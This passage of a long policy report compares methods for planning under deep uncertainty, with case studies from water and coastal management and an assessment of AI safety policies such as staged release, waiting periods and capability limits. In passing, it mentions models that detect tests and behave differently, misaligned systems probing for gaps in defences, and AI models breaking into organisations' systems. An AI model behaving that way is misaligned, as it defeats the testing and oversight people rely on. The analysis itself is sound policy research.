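| What it needs | A model, a range for each uncertain quantity and a definition of failure | A model, a nominal estimate, a scale for errors and a loss limit | A set of distributions, or a record and a value of s, plus a decision rule |
| What it produces | The conditions in which a policy fails | The largest error each policy can tolerate | A range of probabilities and the policies it supports |
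| Does it give a risk bound? | No | No. It gives the u a policy can tolerate, not how high u is | Yes, if the record is accurate and the future resembles it |
| How it can represent unlisted failures | A stand-in variable with a range | A stand-in variable with no upper limit below 1 | One category for every failure that has never happened |
| Where the judgement about them goes | The top of the range | The loss limit and the nominal estimate | The value of s and the decision rule |
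| How an interested party could steer it | End the range just before the failures begin | Choose the limit at which its preferred policy comes first | Choose a small s or a permissive rule, or count easy deployments as comparable |

Supporters of RDM can fairly say that every method needs judgement, and that a prediction is no safer from interested parties than a range is. *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* warns that when a recommendation depends on a forecast, opponents have a reason to attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the policy itself. A range is easier to defend because it claims less, but opponents can still argue about where it should end. In a forum discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an advocate of these methods accepts that choosing relevant scenarios takes "judgment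 calls".

Steering is probably easiest to catch in scenario discovery, because a critic can extend the range and run the model again. A critic of an info-gap analysis can ask for results at other loss limits. Steering is hardest to catch in the record, because an outsider may not know which deployments the company left out or how closely anyone watched them.

### Using them in order

Scenario discovery suits a developer who has many uncertain assumptions and doesn't know which ones matter. Imprecise probabilities suit a regulator who must decide how much experience a company needs before a release, if there is a reliable record to count. Info-gap analysis works best for checking an already chosen plan against a limit that someone else has set.

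Analysts can combine the methods. In *Supporting DMDU*, Kwakkel and Haasnoot break methods for deep uncertainty into building blocks, which makes parts of them easier to combine. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) tests two methods on an invented stretch of the Rhine. One is RDM, and the other plans a sequence of actions and the signals for switching between them. The paper finds them complementary, because RDM identifies the conditions that cause trouble and the other method plans what to do when those conditions appear.

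*A subjective Bayesian framework for synthesizing deep uncertainties* describes a similar sequence for climate risks. Analysts first simulate many futures and explore them without probabilities, then apply a small set of probability distributions. The framework is partly a response to studies that treat every projection as equally likely, an assumption that can underestimate risks and hide uncertainty.

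For the release decision, the developer could start with scenario discovery and then use the record to narrow u. If u is at its upper limit of 0.1, staged release stays within a loss limit of 10 as long as staging catches at least 24 percent of unlisted failures. The developer estimates this share, d, at 0.5, and an info-gap check shows that the estimate can be too high by up to 0.26 without the plan exceeding the loss limit.

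If people notice only half of all failures, u could be as high as 0.2, and staging would have to catch at least 62 percent. The developer's own estimate of d would then be too low for the plan to meet the limit. Before relying on a staged release, the developer should find out how many failures its monitoring misses and how well its containment works. It can do this partly by planting failures and counting how many get through.

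The sequence still depends on the range, the limit and s. A company that runs all three methods also has more settings to adjust until it gets the answer it wants. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the settings before the company runs anything and requiring it to publish every run.

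## What went wrong when these methods met real climate and infrastructure decisions?

Water managers and coastal planners have used methods for deep uncertainty on real decisions for about twenty years, long enough to compare some of their work with what happened. A plan can fail because analysts considered too narrow a range of futures, because their model was wrong, because officials made a poor decision, or because nobody carried the decision out. Some of the best-known failures came from conventional planning, which relies on a forecast or a single set of probabilities.

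| Case | Kind of planning | What happened | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado River rules, 2007 | Conventional | The reservoirs kept falling | Range |
| Colorado River study, 2012 | Robust decision making | It found the danger, but the states couldn't agree on cuts | Decision |
| Louisiana coast | Robust planning | The sea-level range dated quickly, and the state cancelled a major project | Range, then execution |
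| Sea-level projections, 2007 | Conventional | The range left out rapid ice loss | Model |
| UK climate projections, 2009 | Conventional, with detailed probabilities | No known disaster, but the probabilities may be unreliable | Model |
| Australian desalination | Mostly conventional | The drought ended as the plants were opening | Decision |
| Thames Estuary | Adaptive plan | Monitoring brought key dates forward | None so far |

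### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people, and its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River*, a 1922 compact allots 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each half of the basin, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) These allotments total 16.5 million acre-feet a year, but the river's natural flow averaged 15 million between 1906 and 2007.

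In 2007 the federal government adopted rules for sharing water shortages on the Colorado River, after testing them mainly against the river's flows over the past century. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, now calls those rules "not robust enough" in its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026).

The Bureau of Reclamation had already tried robust decision making, with RAND's help, five years after adopting the rules. Its *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) used four scenarios for the river's flow. Three were based on measured flows or on older flows reconstructed from tree rings, and averaged 15.0, 14.7 and 14.9 million acre-feet a year. The fourth used climate models and averaged 13.7 million, with individual futures ranging from 10 to 17 million. Analysts combined these four scenarios with six for demand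 and two sets of operating rules for the years after 2026.

They then used scenario discovery to find the conditions under which the system would fail. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Technical Report G* (2012) counted a future as a failure, for example, if less than 75 million acre-feet passed from the upper basin to the lower over ten years. This happened in 19 percent of futures. In 85 percent of those failures (the coverage), the long-term average flow was below 13.8 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought averaging below 11.2 million. 87 percent of the futures that met both conditions were failures (the density).

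The Colorado River's recent flows are much like the conditions inside the box. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts natural flow this century 21 percent below last century's average, or about 12 million acre-feet a year. Over the past seven years it averaged 10.3 million. An eighth year would need 17.5 million to raise the eight-year average to 11.2 million.

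Lake Mead fell to a record low of 1,040.5 feet above sea level in August 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Lake Mead, the nation's largest reservoir, hits record low water level* (2026). In the 2012 study, the lake dropped below 1,050 feet at some point before the end of 2026 in 31 percent of simulated futures, and below 1,000 feet in 13 percent. Those simulations assumed no new measures to save water. In reality, managers took emergency action for much of the period, and the lake would be even lower if they hadn't.

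The government declared the first shortage on the lower river in August 2021 and has declared one for every year since. Required cuts to Arizona and Nevada in 2022 and 2023 came to about 1.15 million acre-feet. The 2012 study had set the limit for an acceptable shortage at 1 million acre-feet over two years.

The sampled range therefore included what happened. But the analysts weighted the four flow scenarios equally, and three of them had averages close to the historical one, so a manager who read the 31 percent as a probability would have underestimated the risk. As with the Inland Empire's water plan, the description of the dangerous conditions was far more reliable than the share of futures in which they occurred.

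The study also tested remedies, and Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years*, list conservation in cities and on farms among those that consistently helped. In the model, a package costing about $5 billion a year cut the share of years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet from 22 percent to 2 percent. However, the study could not require anyone to pay for the package or use less water.

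### Where the new river rules stand

The Bureau of Reclamation used methods for deep uncertainty to prepare a replacement for the 2007 rules, which expire at the end of 2026. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how it chose 400 possible sequences of river flow. Analysts began with 200 sequences from three sources. An algorithm then added 200 from two other sources, each time picking the sequence least like those already in the set, to fill gaps. The sequences' average flows ranged from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year, and about a tenth averaged less than 11 million.

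This covers dry futures much better than the 2012 study did. It also involved a judgement about likelihood, because analysts first discarded 996 very wet sequences whose high flows they doubted. That seems reasonable, and they disclosed it.

The Colorado River states negotiated for years without reaching agreement. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the government imposed a ten-year framework on 21 August 2026, with detailed rules to follow every two years. Cuts to the lower basin can reach 3 million acre-feet a year, 40 percent of its allotment. The agency warns that even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures.

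Nevada sued the Interior Department within days. *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026) reports that the state could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet. In October Arizona asked to join the case, according to *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan* (Casanova, 2026). In December the Colorado River Research Group wrote that the governance system meant to adapt to changing conditions "has collapsed".

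Robust decision making is supposed to help people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. On the Colorado River, the main dispute is over who should give up water. A better description of the drought does not settle that dispute, and may harden positions by showing each state how much it could lose. The failure since 2012 has been mainly in the decision-making, but the analysis also left out the politics, which made the remedies look easier than they were.

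### Louisiana's cancelled diversion

Louisiana has lost roughly 2,000 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s, partly because levees stop the Mississippi from spreading sediment. The state's 2012 coastal master plan proposed 109 projects costing $50 billion over 50 years. RAND helped build the planning tool used to find sets of projects that did well under different assumptions about sea level, sinking land and other conditions.

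The plan's two main scenarios had the sea rising by 0.27 and 0.45 metres over 50 years. Five years later, the 2017 edition's scenarios ran from 0.43 to 0.83 metres, so the new best case was close to the old worst case. The plan was designed to be robust, but its range of scenarios was too narrow. The damage was limited because state law requires regular updates, which gave planners a chance to correct the range before they had spent most of the money.

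The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion was one of the plan's central projects. It would have let up to 75,000 cubic feet of muddy river water a second through a gate in the levee, and planners expected the basin to have about 20 square miles more land after 50 years than it would without the project. The fresh water would also have damaged oyster and shrimp fisheries and killed many of the area's dolphins.

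Work began in August 2023, funded by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill settlement. Governor Jeff Landry, who took office in January 2024, objected to the project's cost of about $3 billion and its harm to fishing communities. The US Army Corps of Engineers suspended the permit in April 2025, and Louisiana cancelled the project that July after spending more than $500 million.

The plan had tested its projects against different rates of sea-level rise but not against a change of governor, and neither the sea nor the river caused the diversion's cancellation. Whether the cancellation was a mistake depends partly on how people value land in 2070 against fisheries today, so politicians were not simply ignoring good analysis. But planners knew years earlier that fishing communities opposed the diversion, and they could have asked how the rest of the plan would perform without it.

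### Sea level and the missing ice

The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, depending partly on emissions. The report stated that this range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which models could not yet simulate, and warned that larger rises were possible. A planner who used 0.59 metres as the upper limit in a design would have left out those larger rises, much as the Fukushima estimate left out the tsunami.

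| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 with very high emissions | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Outside the range |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | Partly included. Collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | A separate storyline approaches 2 m |

The IPCC calls its 2013 and 2021 sea-level ranges "likely", which means there is up to about a one-in-three chance that the true value falls outside them. To address this, the IPCC included a storyline in 2021 that describes what would happen if ice sheets broke up quickly, but it assigned no probability to that outcome. An engineer can test a design against the storyline but can't calculate an expected loss from it without a probability.

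Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) compared the IPCC's mid-1990s projections of sea-level rise with satellite measurements and found that they were close. The projected rise over 30 years was about 8 centimetres, and the actual rise was about 9. But the projections underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, and errors elsewhere hid much of the gap. A forecast can therefore match the record while underestimating the process that matters most later.

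### Bounding the sea with possibility theory

Le Cozannet, Manceri and Rohmer (2017) tried to turn the IPCC's incomplete statements into bounds. They used possibility theory, a relative of imprecise probability that gives each outcome x a degree of possibility π(x) between 0 and 1. An event is as possible as its most possible outcome, and its probability P(A) lies between two limits:

$$1-\max_{x\notin A}\pi(x)\;\le\;P(A)\;\le\;\max_{x\in A}\pi(x)$$

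In a simplified example, scientists give a two-in-three chance that the sea will rise by 0.5 to 1 metre, and say that a rise of more than 2 metres is physically impossible. Rises within the range get a possibility of 1, everything else up to 2 metres gets one third, and anything higher gets 0. The probability of a rise above 1.5 metres is then between zero and one third.

An analyst who instead fits a bell curve to the same two-in-three range gets a probability of about 0.2 percent. Both answers are consistent with what the scientists said, but the bell curve adds an assumption about the tail that the scientists did not make. Le Cozannet and colleagues found that the commonly used probability distributions covered only a fairly optimistic part of what the IPCC's statements allow. Coastal studies that rely on these distributions would tend to underestimate the chance of severe damage.

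But the upper limit also needs a basis. In 2008 Pfeffer, Harper and O'Neel calculated how fast glaciers would have to move to raise the sea by various amounts, and concluded that a rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 was "physically untenable". When Bamber and colleagues asked ice-sheet experts for their own estimates in 2019, the experts' 90 percent range for high emissions extended beyond that physics-based limit.

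### The UK's detailed probabilities

In 2009 the UK government published climate projections that gave probabilities for each 25-kilometre square of the country, decade by decade, to the end of the century. A council could look up the chance that its summers would warm by more than a given amount. Met Office scientists had run many variants of their climate model, used statistics to fill in the gaps between them, and widened the results to allow for errors in the model's structure.

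The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and the physicist David Stainforth argued in papers from 2013 and 2015 that the models could not support probabilities this detailed. To estimate the structural error, the Met Office had measured how far its model differed from other climate models. This method works only if the models differ from each other in roughly the way they differ from the real climate. But the models share many weaknesses, such as coarse maps of mountains and trouble reproducing the stalled high-pressure systems that bring heatwaves. Anthropic's four overlapping lines of evidence also share weaknesses.

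They also argued that small errors in a model's equations can grow until its detailed forecasts are worthless. A simple equation for the size of an animal population shows how:

$$x_{\text{next}}=r\,x\,(1-x)$$

If x starts at 0.3 and r is 4, x is 0.45 after eight steps. If r is 3.99, which is 0.25% lower, x is 0.01 after eight steps. Nobody could detect so small an error in r from the first two or three steps.

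The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that this proves too little, because climate scientists forecast averages over decades, and averages can be stable even when individual paths are not. Their reply is sound for global temperature, which follows from the balance of energy entering and leaving the planet. It is much less convincing for summer rain in one grid square in Wales, because local rain depends on wind patterns that models reproduce poorly.

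No one has traced a bad investment to the 2009 probabilities, but most of the periods they cover are still to come. The Met Office's 2018 projections kept probabilities but added sets of individual model runs, which planners can use as test cases. The 2009 projections gave extreme sea-level rise separately, as a range of 0.93 to 1.9 metres without a probability, and this now looks wiser than the detailed probabilities they gave elsewhere.

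### Desalination and a drought that ended

From the late 1990s, south-eastern Australia had its worst drought on record. Between 2006 and 2012, the country's largest cities built or began building plants to turn seawater into drinking water. Heavy rain returned in 2010. Sydney's plant stopped producing water in 2012 and restarted only in 2019, when another drought had drained the city's dams. Melbourne's plant delivered no water under its contract until 2017, although the state was paying its owners roughly A$600 million a year.

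The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2011 that building too early in Melbourne and Perth could cost A$3.1 billion to A$4.2 billion over 20 years. A plan can be needlessly expensive if conditions turn out better than planners assumed, and the Bureau of Reclamation cites this danger as a reason to use methods for deep uncertainty.

The decision could have been right even though rain followed, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down. Suppose that running out of water would cost Melbourne A$60 billion. Paying A$600 million a year to prevent that is worthwhile if the chance of running out is above 1 percent a year. Perth's experience also supports the decision, since its rainfall never recovered and desalination now supplies almost half of its water.

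Sydney is the clearest case of a mistake, because the state government abandoned a cheaper, adaptive plan. The 2006 water plan was to prepare a desalination plant but start construction only if the dams fell to about 30 percent of capacity. This signpost would have kept most of the protection at a small part of the cost. The government went ahead with the plant in 2007, before the dams had fallen that far, and signed the main contract after rain had begun to refill them.

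### The Thames plan that changed its dates

London relies on the Thames Barrier, a set of gates that has closed against high tides since the early 1980s. In 2012 the UK's Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect the city until the end of the century. Planners set out several sequences of measures, from raising walls to building a new barrier, and worked out how much sea-level rise each could handle, rather than choosing one defence to match one forecast. The most extreme case they considered was a 2.7-metre rise in peak water levels.

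The date for a decision depends on how fast the sea is rising and how long a project takes:

$$\text{years left to decide}=\frac{\text{further rise the defences can take}}{\text{rate of rise}}-\text{years needed to build}$$

In an invented example, a city's sea defences can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and replacing them takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, the city has 70 years to decide on a replacement. Doubling the rate to 10 millimetres cuts that to 20 years.

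The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and development along the river. It also watches how often the barrier closes, because frequent use leaves less time for maintenance. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. After a ten-year review, the agency updated the plan in 2023. It moved the deadline for choosing a long-term replacement for the barrier from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for raising upstream defences from 2065 to 2050.

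The plan was designed to let its dates change, so this counts in its favour. It will face a harder test when someone has to pay for a new barrier. In both Sydney and Louisiana, the government dropped a careful plan at that stage.

### Is there evidence that the methods improve outcomes?

There is very little evidence that these methods improved outcomes. Analysts who worked on a plan write most of the case studies about it, and they usually report that officials found the process useful. In comments on the Colorado plan, a coalition of conservation groups went a little further, crediting the analysis with showing that temporary crisis measures can't work in the long run (Audubon, 2026). But the comments don't show that the analysis helped the reservoirs, which are still at record lows.

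In many studies, an adaptive plan outperforms a fixed one across thousands of simulated futures. But researchers usually design and test the plan with the same model, so a mechanism missing from that model can't affect how either plan scores.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) ran one of the few experiments. They asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, and gave some of them scenarios and others a probabilistic forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those given scenarios were significantly more likely to choose policies that did well across the whole range of scenarios, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This shows that the format of an analysis can change a decision, but because the fishery was invented, the experiment can't show that the new decision is better in the real world.

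No study appears to have compared places that used these methods with similar places that didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult because the Colorado River has no close match, results take decades, and agencies that can afford a RAND study are probably better run to begin with. Researchers could at least check whether the conditions identified in old studies led to the failures those studies predicted. The 2012 Colorado study would do fairly well on that test, although an analysis can predict failures correctly without preventing any of them.

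### What these planners had that AI developers lack

In most of these cases, people caused more of the surprises than nature did. River flows and sea levels mostly stayed within ranges that someone had considered, while governments sued each other, changed their minds or acted before a trigger was reached. AI policymakers face similar problems without several of the advantages these planners had.

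Physical laws limited what the climate and water models could get wrong, so analysts on the Colorado could disagree about future rain and still agree on how a given flow would affect Lake Mead. Scientists later dropped the 2-metre limit on sea-level rise, but it was definite enough to test and revise. Models of AI policy have no comparable laws to constrain them or limits to test.

They also had long records. Engineers have measured the Colorado River's flow for more than a century, and tree rings show a severe drought in the late 1500s that planners now use as a test. Advanced AI has a record of only a few years.

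The quantities that mattered were easy to observe. A lake's surface is at 1,040 feet whether or not anyone is measuring it. The nearest equivalents for AI are test results, which can mislead if a model detects the test and behaves differently.

Slow change may have been the greatest advantage. The Thames planners brought a decision forward by ten years and still had 17 years to make it. If an AI safeguard takes two years to put in place and developers release a new model every four months, they will release six models before the safeguard is ready. The number of years left to decide in the Thames formula can then be negative from the start, and a signpost triggered only by clear evidence of danger will come too late.

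## Which AI policies hold up when the dangers are only partly known?

Some people think unknown dangers are reason enough to slow AI down until the risks are better understood. They argue that advanced AI could fail in ways nobody has imagined, and that some of those failures could be too severe for anyone to recover from.

As it stands, this argument would count against every new technology, since any of them can fail in ways no one has imagined. New technologies can also bring benefits that no one foresaw. The physicists who made the first laser in 1960 did not build it for eye surgery or supermarket checkouts. Delay can do unforeseen harm too, for instance if a less careful developer takes the lead, or if a pandemic arrives that better AI could have stopped.

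Suppose that holding back in the invented release decision also causes unlisted harms with an expected loss of w. The total loss from holding back is then 8.2 + 10u + w, where u is the probability of an unlisted failure. Holding back beats staged release only when u is above (5.8 + w)/40, which is 0.145 if w is 0 and 0.245 if w is 4. A developer who leaves out w is assuming it is zero, which is the same mistake as leaving out u.

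### Alexander and Cowen

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that AI would bring radical uncertainty, that nobody is good at predicting the long-run effects of such technologies, and that extinction, like every other particular future, was a distant possibility. He concluded that we should go ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He argued that if an alien starship were approaching Earth, knowing nothing about its crew would be no reason to relax.

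Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety, but Alexander also suggested that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50 percent. This has the same problem as the bag of marbles described above, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The probability of disaster is one half if the options are "disaster or no disaster", but one quarter if they are "disaster, stagnation, slow progress or a boom".

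Cowen's case also depended less on uncertainty than Alexander's label suggests. Cowen argued that AI could help with other threats to human survival, and that if the United States waited, China might build the technology instead. People can use evidence to argue about these downsides of delay.

Cowen also argued that because destroying is easier than creating, people who speculate freely about the future tend to become pessimistic. That may well bias their imagination, but destroying really is easier, which gives caution some support. There are many more ways to break a power grid than to improve it, so a surprise in a system that people depend on is more likely to be bad than good.

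### What waiting is worth

The case for caution is stronger when one choice rules out the others. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision of whether to build on a natural area. People who wait can still build later, but people who build now can't get the wilderness back if they later learn it was valuable. Waiting therefore has extra value, called option value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

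Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that u is 0 and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.1. The average is 0.02, so full release has an expected loss of 3 and staged release 3.4. But suppose also that full release is irreversible, because the developer would publish the model and anyone could copy it. A developer who waits and learns that u is 0.1 can choose a staged release and lose 7.4 instead of 11. With m for the probability that the wait reveals the true value of u,

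$$\text{value of waiting}=m\times 0.2\times(11-7.4)=0.72\,m$$

Delaying a model's release is worthwhile if the expected benefit of what the developer learns in the meantime exceeds the losses from delay. If nobody learns anything, waiting has no value and the developer faces the same decision later. This is a real difficulty with unlisted failures, because nobody knows what to test for. Waiting is also less valuable if the release can be reversed, because the developer can then learn from the model's use and withdraw it if necessary.

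Waiting can cause irreversible losses too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, recounts that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would frighten investors and be hard to reverse. According to the post, never developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

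The argument about investors seems weak, because AI funding recovered after collapsing in the 1970s and again around 1990, whereas extinction is permanent. For smaller catastrophes, the losses are closer to those from a funding collapse, and the developer has to compare the two.

### Plans that can change

Plans that keep later choices open have option value, because people can change course as they learn more about the dangers. In adaptive planning, people take a first step that makes sense now, name the signs that would show it is no longer enough, and prepare the next step before they need it, as London's flood planners did for the Thames. AI developers do something similar with "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have particular safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, whenever that happens. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha,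 Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes these commitments as a way to partly avoid relying on prediction.

A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose that a score on some test doubles every D months, and that a safeguard takes R months to prepare. To have the safeguard ready when the score reaches a dangerous level, the developer has to start at

$$\text{trigger}=\text{dangerous level}\times 2^{-R/D}$$

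If the score doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year, the trigger is one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the dangerous level could be as low as a quarter of the developer's estimate, a cautious trigger is 1/32 of that estimate. Triggers this early will produce false alarms, and Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

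A signpost can track how often people are surprised, even though it cannot describe a failure that nobody has thought of. A regulator could watch the share of reported incidents that are new in type, the number of serious incidents that outsiders found first, or the size of the errors in forecasts made before release. Anthropic did something similar when it raised its risk rating after break-ins that its analysis had not anticipated, although it had not agreed in advance to do so.

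### Five proposals

For each of the main policies now under discussion, we can ask which unlisted failures it would limit, what we would lose by adopting it if the danger turned out not to exist, and whether it could take effect too late.

| Policy | Unlisted failures it limits | Cost if there is no danger | Could it act too late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Those that appear in early use and can be undone | A short delay | Yes, if a failure is rare, slow or happens before release |
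| Capability thresholds | Those that need an ability the tests measure | Low until a model crosses one | Yes, if tests miss the ability or safeguards aren't ready |
| Waiting period | Those that testers find during the wait | Slower research and perhaps a lost lead | It needs no warning sign, but it may end too soon |
| Limit on capability | Those that need abilities above the limit | Possibly very large | Yes, if the limit is too high |
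| Resilience | Those whose damage people can contain or repair | Low, since it also helps in ordinary disasters | Yes, if people start building it too late |

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. In the release decision, this is 1.4 worse than full release if there are no unlisted failures. Staged release works best for failures that are common and quick, because the first users may never encounter a rare one and slow harms are hard to catch. One of Mengesha's examples is psychological harm that develops in vulnerable people after long use of a model, for which current safety policies have no trigger.

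Even when the developer notices a failure, withdrawing the model may not undo it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety argument for a fictional robotics company that writes its software with an AI agent. It identifies three problems with relying on the company to take the agent offline: time passes between detection and response, AI capabilities may grow in the meantime, and the company may already have shipped some of the agent's code in its products.

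Staging also does not address failures inside the company. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders know far less about how developers make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold can stop even failures that nobody has listed, but only if they need the ability it measures. A threshold for help with biological weapons offers no protection against a failure that depends on some other ability. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU's code of practice requires, and that some treat reaching a threshold as a reason to stop a release, while others treat it as a reason to strengthen safeguards.

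Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. They also note that Anthropic's policy now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. This condition is understandable for a company in a race, but if every company adopted it, they could all cross a threshold while waiting for someone else to stop.

In experiments on climate cooperation, players can pay to avoid a catastrophe that strikes if their group's contributions fall below a threshold. Mengesha reports that contributions collapse when players don't know where the threshold lies, even among players who would prefer everyone to cooperate. This suggests a serious risk that cooperation will also fail among AI companies that disagree about where the danger begins, since they are in a similar position.

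### A wait between model generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Companies would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This would give testers time with each such model before it could pass a hidden flaw on to its successor. The wait would apply whether or not anyone had seen a danger, which is an advantage against failures that nobody can describe.

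Someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its waiting period, so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. The company would file a digital fingerprint of the exact version with an auditor, which would start the waiting period.

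The same post warns that more capable models may have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only during long tasks or when many copies work together. It therefore suggests starting with a 10-day wait and perhaps lengthening it to 90 days.

Waiting periods are expected to delay AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are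 small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might add.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison is fair about speed, but it leaves out what developers might learn during the wait. Two weeks of testing would barely slow progress, but the wait is worthwhile if it reveals a flaw that testers would otherwise have missed. The option-value formula represents this learning as m, which nobody appears to have estimated for a wait of 14 or 90 days.

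Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. Even a short delay can set back a company acting alone. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small.

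The disagreement is mostly about how much is left to discover. A 90-day wait is a good policy if a competent team can find the remaining problems in that time, but it isn't nearly enough if those problems require a new science of how these systems work. Under either view, a waiting period is a reasonable first step if governments can lengthen it, as Amodei proposes.

### A limit on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its authors include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence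 to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

Such a limit would stop more unlisted failures than any other policy in the table, because it would rule out every failure that needs an ability above the limit. If the danger were absent, people would also lose more under this policy than under the others, because they would give up the benefits of more capable systems. The limit would not stop failures below it. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems without being superintelligent.

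The limit needs a measure, and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki has proposed perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

A shared number could help companies coordinate, as the climate experiments suggest, but only if they believe it indicates the danger. Perplexity is an incomplete indicator because a company could make a system much more capable without changing the model's perplexity, by training it further with reinforcement learning, giving it better tools or running many copies together. An unlisted failure that depended on any of these could therefore occur without a change in perplexity.

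### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favour a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. Two of them had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

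Resilience measures include backup power, offline records and staff who can run a hospital without its computers. They work whether the disruption comes from an AI system, a criminal or a storm, so nobody has to foresee the cause. If these measures cut the damage from every uncaught failure in the release decision by 30 percent, they save 0.3 + 30u under full release. They are then worth buying for less than 0.3 even if u is zero, and if u is 0.1 they save 3.3.

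But the saving depends on the 30 percent, which may not hold in the worst cases. A capable misaligned system could look for gaps in the defences, and backup generators don't help against a failure that kills everyone. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle therefore see little use in resilience. Kapoor and colleagues reject this expectation as technological determinism. Even if they are wrong, resilience would still reduce the damage from less capable systems.

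Planners can also prepare for the wrong thing. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the UK, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Mengesha also expects companies to invest too little in resilience, because its benefits are spread across society while a few organisations bear the costs.

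### Who responds when prevention fails?

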